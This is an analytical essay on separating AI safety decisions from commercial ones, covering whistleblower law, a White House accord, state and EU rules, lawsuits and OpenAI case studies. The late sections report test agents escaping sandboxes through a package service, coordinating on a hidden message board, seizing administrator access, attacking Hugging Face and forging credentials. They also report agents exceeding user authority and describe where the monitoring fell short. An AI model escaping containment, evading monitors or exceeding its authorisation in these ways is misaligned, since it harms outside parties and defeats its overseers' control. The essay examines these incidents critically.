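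Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report conduct that they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, certain other federal frauds or a breach of SEC rules. They can report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can win back her job and lost pay. She only has to show that her report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

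This law is a poor fit for AI safety. OpenAI has no listed shares, so its staff generally can't use it. Anthropic's staff now can, but only for the subjects it covers. A researcher who reported that Anthropic had hidden a failed test from investors might have a case, but she probably wouldn't if she reported only that the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. They may also report a breach of SB 53, such as a large developer not following the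 safety framework it must publish. The burden of proof is much the same as under section 806.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves safety, so a salesperson who overhears an executive ordering the safety team to drop a test has no protection under it. The law covers reports only to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists. If a company promises little in the framework it publishes under the law, its employees will also have fewer breaches to report.

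SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Management may run this channel, unlike the audit committee's channel for accounting complaints, so directors may again depend on management's summary. A quarterly summary may also reach them weeks after a launch.

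Several developers had channels for raising concerns before the law required them. OpenAI has a policy on raising concerns and an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. A hotline achieves little if employees fear the consequences of using it. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing stock they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman apologised and the company dropped the terms.

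### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. The researchers warned that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

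Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

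OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, and that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out," and that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They didn't specify what the researchers had shared.

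Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said in a statement carried by the advocacy news site Common Dreams that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers." The public evidence doesn't establish that. A company must be able to punish someone who gives away its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more of them. But OpenAI both made the accusation and ruled on it, and it has asked outsiders to trust its investigation of employees who had helped outsiders examine one of its worst failures. Both accounts could be partly true, because the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces less strictly when the information helps sell a product.

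SB 53 might only partly help the researchers. The law doesn't list METR as a recipient of protected disclosures, so it probably doesn't protect what they told METR. It might protect their warnings to managers if they reasonably believed that the loss of monitoring created a catastrophic danger. They would have to show that those warnings contributed to their dismissals, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information.

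Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept the relationship, signing METR as one of four evaluators in November, but gave it less than it had asked for. Balesni later wrote, in a post that thezvi reproduced, that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

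The Safety and Security Committee is better placed than any outsider to find out what happened. It could ask for the investigation file, hear from the three researchers, and compare their punishment with what OpenAI did to employees who mishandled commercial information. The answer also matters for the new evaluators, because an employee who wants to tell Apollo about a test that her team quietly reran may have to tell OpenAI first, a few weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over what they had told outsiders.

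## Public commitments, laws and enforcement

No federal law required OpenAI and Anthropic to give evaluators access, so they could bargain over it. But on 29 September 2026 their leaders had joined those of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is his term for AI). The companies publicly promised oversight similar to what Sarbanes-Oxley requires for financial accounts. The promise is voluntary, so its value depends on how precise it is and who can act if a company breaks it.

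### The accord beside Sarbanes-Oxley

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control.

| Layer of the accord | Closest counterpart in accounting | What the accord lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and use | Financial controls, which management assesses each year under section 404 | A published assessment that the chief executive must sign |
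| An internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit, which the New York Stock Exchange requires | Protection of the team's jobs and budget from management |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | The outside accounting firm | A definition of independence, required qualifications and a testing standard |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports | The audit committee under section 301 | Authority to hire and dismiss the auditor, or to stop a release |

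An article in the National Law Review pointed out several of these gaps and added that the accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't make them publish the auditor's findings. By contrast, a chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years under section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley.

A signatory could keep every promise in the accord and still release a model that its evaluator considers dangerous. Suppose the chief executive hires a small testing firm and limits its contract to biological weapons. The firm finds three weaknesses and asks for the launch to be delayed by a month. A committee of three outside directors tells management to fix them, but accepts a schedule that completes the repairs two months after the launch. The company has still met the accord's terms, because it has controls, an internal team, an outside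 evaluator and a committee that is making sure the weaknesses are fixed. Under rules like those for auditing company accounts, the committee would have hired the firm, a common standard would have determined what the firm had to examine, and government-backed inspectors could have reviewed its work.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, defends the accord's looseness because it lets developers choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. The institute also expects the audits to help courts distinguish a reckless company from one that followed best practice and had an accident. The National Law Review article similarly argues that a law requiring good controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than one that prescribes technical safeguards.

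Both arguments support flexible tests better than they support leaving "independent" undefined. A rule barring auditors from selling consulting to their clients won't become obsolete when a new model appears. The accord also omits inspections of auditors, which have some of the better evidence among the parts of Sarbanes-Oxley. It keeps the independent committee, even though researchers have struggled to find its effect.

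The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may fill some gaps themselves. They would then be writing the standards used to judge them. They could also get into legal trouble, because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses may break antitrust law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

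### Committees at companies with a controlling founder

OpenAI and Anthropic have board committees for safety. It is unclear whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have assigned safety to a particular committee since September. The accord asks each company only to designate one, so an existing audit committee would qualify. In 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust troubles by spending $500 million on compliance over ten years and creating a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Alphabet could also designate that committee.

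A committee's power also depends on who elects its members. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta because some of his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. At Nvidia, by contrast, each share has one vote, and Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive, owns less than 4% of the shares.

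Suppose Meta had a safety committee of three independent directors, and they refused to approve a model whose delay would cost $400 million. If Zuckerberg disagreed, he could ask the full board to take the decision away from the committee. If the board sided with the committee, he could elect different directors at the next annual meeting, because all the other shareholders combined would have only 39% of the votes. The three directors could still resign in public, which would embarrass the company but wouldn't stop the release.

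A founder's majority control may also help safety when the founder is cautious. If Zuckerberg wanted to hold back a profitable model, no investor could remove him for it, whereas the chief executive of a company without a controlling shareholder might lose the job. But when the founder is not cautious, which is when separation matters, the same control makes the committee almost useless.

Independence tests based on fees don't address this problem, but a company could do so by giving the committee a veto in its charter and requiring two-thirds of all votes to remove a member for a safety decision. Zuckerberg, with 61% of the votes, would then need support from other shareholders. The accord contains no such rule.

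### What the laws require

Most new AI laws require developers to disclose how they manage risk. A law could also forbid the person responsible for sales from making safety decisions, but American legislators have mostly avoided that.

| Law or code | Disclosure and audit | Separation from commercial decisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework and incident reports | None required; the developer describes its own governance |
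| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety audits | Indirect, through the auditor |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Checks on the organisations that audit AI | Concerns the auditor, not the developer's decision |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, reports to regulators and some outside evaluation | Partial: separates an executive who monitors risk from research and product development |
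| FRONTIER Act (proposed federal law) | Independent outside evaluation | Includes corporate governance, in terms that Congress could still change |

SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. A company could satisfy the disclosure rule by writing that its chief executive decides on every release after consulting the head of sales. But it may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer would therefore take a greater legal risk by ignoring its safety committee if its framework had promised the committee the final word.

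New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but requires faster incident reports. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of who made the release decision. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's SB 53.

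Illinois went further on checking by requiring safety audits, a requirement Crowell & Moring singles out. An audit can show that a company ignored its own rules, but the auditor doesn't take part in the decision to release. In California, SB 813 as first introduced would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. According to Crowell & Moring, California enacted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. This partly answers the question of who is qualified, which the accord left open.

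The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to requiring separation inside a company. It expects a developer to make an executive board member responsible for supporting and monitoring how it manages severe risks. That person may not also run activities that create those risks, such as research or product development. The developer must assign oversight to a board committee or similar body, and internal assurance to someone such as the head of internal audit. The code also calls for safety staff to have the incentives and independence they need to assess risks without bias.

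The code also allows a developer to go ahead with a release only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it has set in advance. The developer writes and applies those criteria, so the chief executive can still make the final decision. The code separates the adviser from the product organisation but does not give the adviser a veto.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. But the AI Act binds them all in Europe, and a company that doesn't follow the code has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $3 billion,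 which is large enough to compare with the cost of a delay.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describes as covering risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. It could turn much of the accord into law. Its effect on the separation of safety and revenue decisions would depend on how it defines "strong corporate governance", which could mean a committee with a veto or a paragraph in an annual report.

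### The Federal Trade Commission and public promises

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices even if no law specifically covers AI. The Cato Institute notes that signing the accord in public may have exposed the companies to this power. The FTC would have to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their choices. A false claim that an outside firm had tested a product might meet that standard. Proving that a committee wasn't "independent" would be harder if nobody had defined the word.

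Meta has already been through this process over privacy. In 2012 the FTC finalised an order against Meta, then called Facebook, for deceiving users about how it shared their information. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order. In 2019 it accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter one.

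The new order required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board, with members chosen by an independent nominating committee. Zuckerberg controlled most shareholder votes, so the order required a supermajority to remove a member. An outside assessor had to do its own testing instead of relying mainly on management's statements, and report to the committee every quarter. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor. Zuckerberg personally had to certify that the company was complying, and could face penalties for a false certification.

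That order contained much of what the accord lacks, and it applied to a company where one founder controls the vote. It shows that regulators know how to write such terms. But the FTC took seven years to get from the first order to the stronger second one, and in 2023 it accused Meta of breaking the second order too, partly because the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. Meta disputed the accusation. The assessor seems to have made weaknesses easier to see without ensuring that the company fixed them.

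Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the FTC is investigating AI developers across the industry, which could take years. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four officials leading Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate federal policy to keep America's lead in AI. Trump wants AI companies to police themselves, while Ferguson has to police them and is also supposed to promote their success.

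The Cato Institute worries instead that officials could use the accord to punish a company they dislike, because it doesn't define "robust" controls or specify what the government may do about weak ones. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models makes this fear reasonable. A clearer accord would make it harder for companies to pretend to comply and for officials to invent violations.

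Another weakness of laws against deception is that they can discourage companies from making specific safety promises. If a developer promises that a committee can veto any release and then ignores its veto, the FTC has a good deception case, but it has no such case against a rival that never promised a veto. A careful lawyer may therefore advise a company to describe its safety arrangements as vaguely as possible. The FTC can also challenge practices as unfair without showing a broken promise, but it must then show substantial harm, or likely harm, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

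### Shareholders and securities regulators

Investors gain more ways to enforce a company's promises once it lists its shares. If Anthropic's prospectus contained a material falsehood about its safety oversight, people who bought the shares it offered could sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that anyone lied. For later statements, investors and the SEC can use Rule 10b-5, which also covers private share sales such as OpenAI's, but they would have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

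These laws protect investors against losses on their shares. Suppose Anthropic had told buyers that a committee reviewed every release, when it had reviewed none. If the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $73 when the truth came out, a buyer in the offering might recover up to $10 a share. If an unreviewed model injured thousands of other people while the shares kept rising, the investors would have no loss to recover, even though the statement was false.

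Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Delaware courts normally make this very difficult, but they have been less forgiving when directors neglected a product's basic safety. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. Boeing's directors later settled a similar case over the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

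Such cases give an AI company's board a strong reason to set up a safety committee and read its reports, but much less reason to obey it. Directors who monitor a serious risk in good faith and then make a bad decision will usually win if sued, because their duty is to try to oversee the company, and courts don't require them to choose the safest course.

Delaware law also lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue to make its directors balance profit against the public interest. At Anthropic's offer price, that is about 24,100 shares. But members of the public who are harmed can't sue this way unless they also own enough stock, and the shareholders who can sue stand to lose money if they win a long delay.

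Crowell & Moring reports that an advisory committee recommended in 2025 that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee their use of AI. Investors could then see, for example, if a company's safety committee met twice a year and had no staff, but most investors might not object to that.

### California sues OpenAI

State attorneys general can act for people who own no shares. In October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that his office had won concessions from OpenAI to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition argued that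 evidence from Musk's court case against Sam Altman showed OpenAI abandoning its charitable mission for profit.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC as defendants. It makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, but none for breaking the 2025 deal. A developer with no foundation, safety committee or special promise to the state could face the same two claims.

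California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If the state proves that managers knew their safeguards were inadequate and carried on to save time, it will have shown more than a technical mistake.

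A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A judge weighing the two would count harm to strangers in full, which a company guided by its own finances would not do. OpenAI could reply that testing dangerous models has great social value. Its staff may need to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what the model can do, so the complaint's criticism of that practice is weaker than its allegation that OpenAI tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape.

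The state has asked the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return money to those who lost it, and impose penalties. These remedies don't include changes to OpenAI's board or to its safety committee's powers. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported that California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be

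80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

or a thousandth of the cost of the $400 million delay in the earlier example. The number could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, California counted individual marketing messages and won about $302 million. The 80 incidents also weren't necessarily 80 cyberattacks, although Bonta has sometimes spoken as if they were comparable with the attack on Hugging Face.

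OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other laboratories have disclosed similar incidents. Those disclosures may show that the problem is hard, but they don't refute the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. No court had ruled on either claim in the days after the filing.

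California's suit was the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. More may follow, since fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Florida had already sued in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and its suit challenges the company's motives more directly. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleged that OpenAI and Altman put speed to market and commercial gain ahead of safety.

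California has its own financial interest in the AI industry. Heavy venture capital investment in the state's AI companies, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a state that depends on AI companies for tax revenue might hesitate to seek an order that stopped their most profitable work for months.

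Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of OpenAI's agents, and that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened. That account may matter more than the monitoring for separating safety decisions from revenue decisions. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, California could ask for the messages in which managers decided to continue the tests, and for whatever the Safety and Security Committee received. Those documents might show whether anyone weighed the schedule against the danger. If OpenAI settles before trial, the public may never see them.

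## What happened when safety and revenue collided

Unless a court makes OpenAI's internal records public, outsiders have to judge how well separation works from the few cases where caution visibly threatened a developer's business. The same questions apply to each case: how much money was at stake, who decided, whether a body separate from the business acted, and what else could explain the result. In the earliest case, the overseers had full legal power over the company but lost within days.

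### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders who held no OpenAI stock: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. The nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no vote, so the four needed no one else's consent. They said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." Within five days he had his job back, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner had agreed to leave the board.

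OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms without Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned.

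Microsoft made the employees' threat to resign credible by offering jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any employees who followed them. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and had rights to use much of its technology. Employees who moved to Microsoft could have kept their salaries and continued their projects.

The investors had a weak legal case because OpenAI had told them that its mission came before their returns. Some still looked into suing the directors. The investors could also apply pressure more simply, by withholding the billions of dollars more that OpenAI needed for chips.

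Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to resign. If the directors had refused, they would have controlled a company with few employees, while the people who knew how to build its models continued the work at Microsoft, which had no duty to OpenAI's mission. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission." That could be true if the dangerous work stopped, but it was hard to defend if the work merely moved to another company.

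The board also handled the dismissal badly. It told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement and gave employees no evidence for its decision. Its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, soon supported Altman's return, and the board replaced her within three days. Money may not explain all of the revolt, since many employees may have signed the letter because they trusted Altman more than directors they barely knew, and nobody can say how many would have signed without the share sale.

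### The dispute over the board's reasons

People still disagree about whether the directors dismissed Altman over safety. The board that succeeded them hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the investigation in March 2024 but never released the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, had also said that the directors had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

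Toner's emphasis was different in 2024, when she said Altman had repeatedly misinformed the board about the company's few formal safety processes. The issue came up again in the spring of 2026, when a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning their charitable mission. Courthouse News reported that former directors and a former employee testified to having raised concerns about safety processes. Toner said the mission of benefiting humanity was "deeply related" to safety. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it ruled on Musk's claims, not on why the board had acted in 2023.

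The two accounts are compatible. Directors can't oversee safety tests if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about those tests, even if they have no quarrel with him over any particular model. But this makes the 2023 dismissal a poor example of a board trying to stop a dangerous release, and better evidence about whether a board can enforce its decisions. The directors had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, but the employees, Microsoft and the investors together had the means to reverse the decision.

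### Zico Kolter's testimony

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without dismissing anyone, which should provoke less resistance than a dismissal would. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in late 2025 that the committee could request delays until certain protections were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*.

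Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026, where he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the committee had also delayed a model on many other occasions by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a separated body has delayed a frontier developer's models. He had first-hand knowledge and could have faced prosecution for lying. His account of the informal delays is also plausible, since a committee can hold up a launch by refusing to finish its review until it gets an answer. But the testimony helped OpenAI, which was defending its commitment to its mission in the same trial.

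Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The two requests may have come before the October 2025 restructuring, because the committee had existed since 2024 and Kolter said the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers it already had. If so, they aren't evidence of how the rule that OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' interests in safety decisions works in practice.

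The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee enough to accept expensive delays. It may also mean that the committee asked only for delays that lost the company little money. If engineers were already going to miss a launch date by two weeks, nobody would object to a request for a two-week delay. A request for a three-month delay just before a major launch would be a much better test of the committee's power.

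It would also help to know how many models the committee reviewed, since two formal requests in five reviews would suggest a more active overseer than two in fifty.

### The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack

Employees made the decisions that preceded OpenAI's worst known accident, apparently without the committee's involvement. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The agents could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents used this service to escape the sandboxes.

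On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first message for other agents on the package service. Two weeks later, another agent tricked the service into sending a request to the internet on its behalf. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours in late May. By 26 June agents had gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it.

OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day. They closed one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages. But the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board that the other team had seen in May. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained access to the internet and set up a new message board.

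Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test set, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

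Revenue was indirectly at stake, because OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and stopping them for a month could have delayed a product. No public document shows that anyone considered that delay when OpenAI restarted the tests. An ordinary mistake is enough to explain the decision, because the people who approved it lacked the most important information.

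Cost may have mattered earlier, when OpenAI chose what to monitor. Its automated monitors read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they didn't run on these tests. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs. Its newer, wider monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, and avoiding that expense is the kind of small budget decision through which money can affect safety long before a launch meeting. But OpenAI may simply have misjudged where the danger was.

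OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, since the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

The SSC had no known part in this. Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, its power to stop a release was irrelevant, because the harm came from a test and the model that caused most of the harm was never meant for release.

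### Who ordered the summer pauses?

After discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restarted each part of this work once that part met stricter security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

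OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it said that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity risk rating in its safety framework, and that it would slow the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

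OpenAI said the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. A rough calculation shows the scale. Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip cost $3 an hour, the use of 100,000 for two weeks would cost

100,000 × $3 × 24 × 14 = about $101 million

The pause probably wasted less than that, because OpenAI could use the chips for smaller experiments and safety work. Lost sales could have cost far more. Losing a tenth of sales for four weeks would cost a company with annual revenue of $50 billion about $385 million, close to the $400 million in the earlier example. However, OpenAI hadn't announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how many weeks of sales it gave up.

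OpenAI presented the pauses as the company's decisions. Its only disclosure about the SSC's role in the response came on 21 July, when it said it was reviewing the attack "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026). It didn't mention the committee when it announced the training pause on 18 August or published its findings on 26 August. The committee usually operates confidentially, so the public wouldn't know whether it demanded the pause, approved it or merely heard about it.

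Management also had strong self-interested reasons to stop. By 19 July the agents had gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and could reach secrets stored there. Continuing would have endangered OpenAI's property as well as other people's, so even a chief executive who cared only about profit might have ordered a halt.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was a harder case, because much of the danger was to people outside the company. When OpenAI gave the model its Critical rating on 1 September, it also judged the safeguards good enough for release. It began the release two days later.

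OpenAI supported its decision with several comparisons. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts that people had written to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also recreated the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted targets that a cheating model might attack. Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

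The results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and chose which ones to publish. The model refused 91.5% of the trick requests, leaving other safeguards to catch the remaining 8.5%. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI stressed, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that another internal model from the same family had used a leftover signing key to make itself a new administrator credential during testing.

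OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses repairing their own security flaws. The company gave up some usefulness, and probably some sales, to protect outsiders. But it still released its most valuable product less than four weeks after first warning about it.

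Releasing Astra with these restrictions could be a good outcome, since they targeted the specific danger and a longer delay would have kept the model from millions of harmless users. But OpenAI may also have started from the need to launch and looked for safeguards that would permit it. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI had decided in advance which results would stop the release.

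OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions under the company's framework, so it should have seen the evidence on Astra. OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee voted, demanded changes or asked for more time. Paul Christiano didn't join the committee until six days after the release began.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

On 28 September, during its 11-day pause in training and testing, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. That month it had also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and visited government websites without permission.

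Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness" on difficult tasks. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones, but apparently too willing to exceed its authority.

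OpenAI announced the decision one day before its annual conference for software developers, when a new model would have been especially useful. But the company had released the original Astra that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. A spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI could therefore hold back one model and still have other new models to sell.

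OpenAI's customers also had reason to welcome the decision, because the defect that worried the company's safety staff made the product worse. Management might therefore have made the same choice without any concern for the public.

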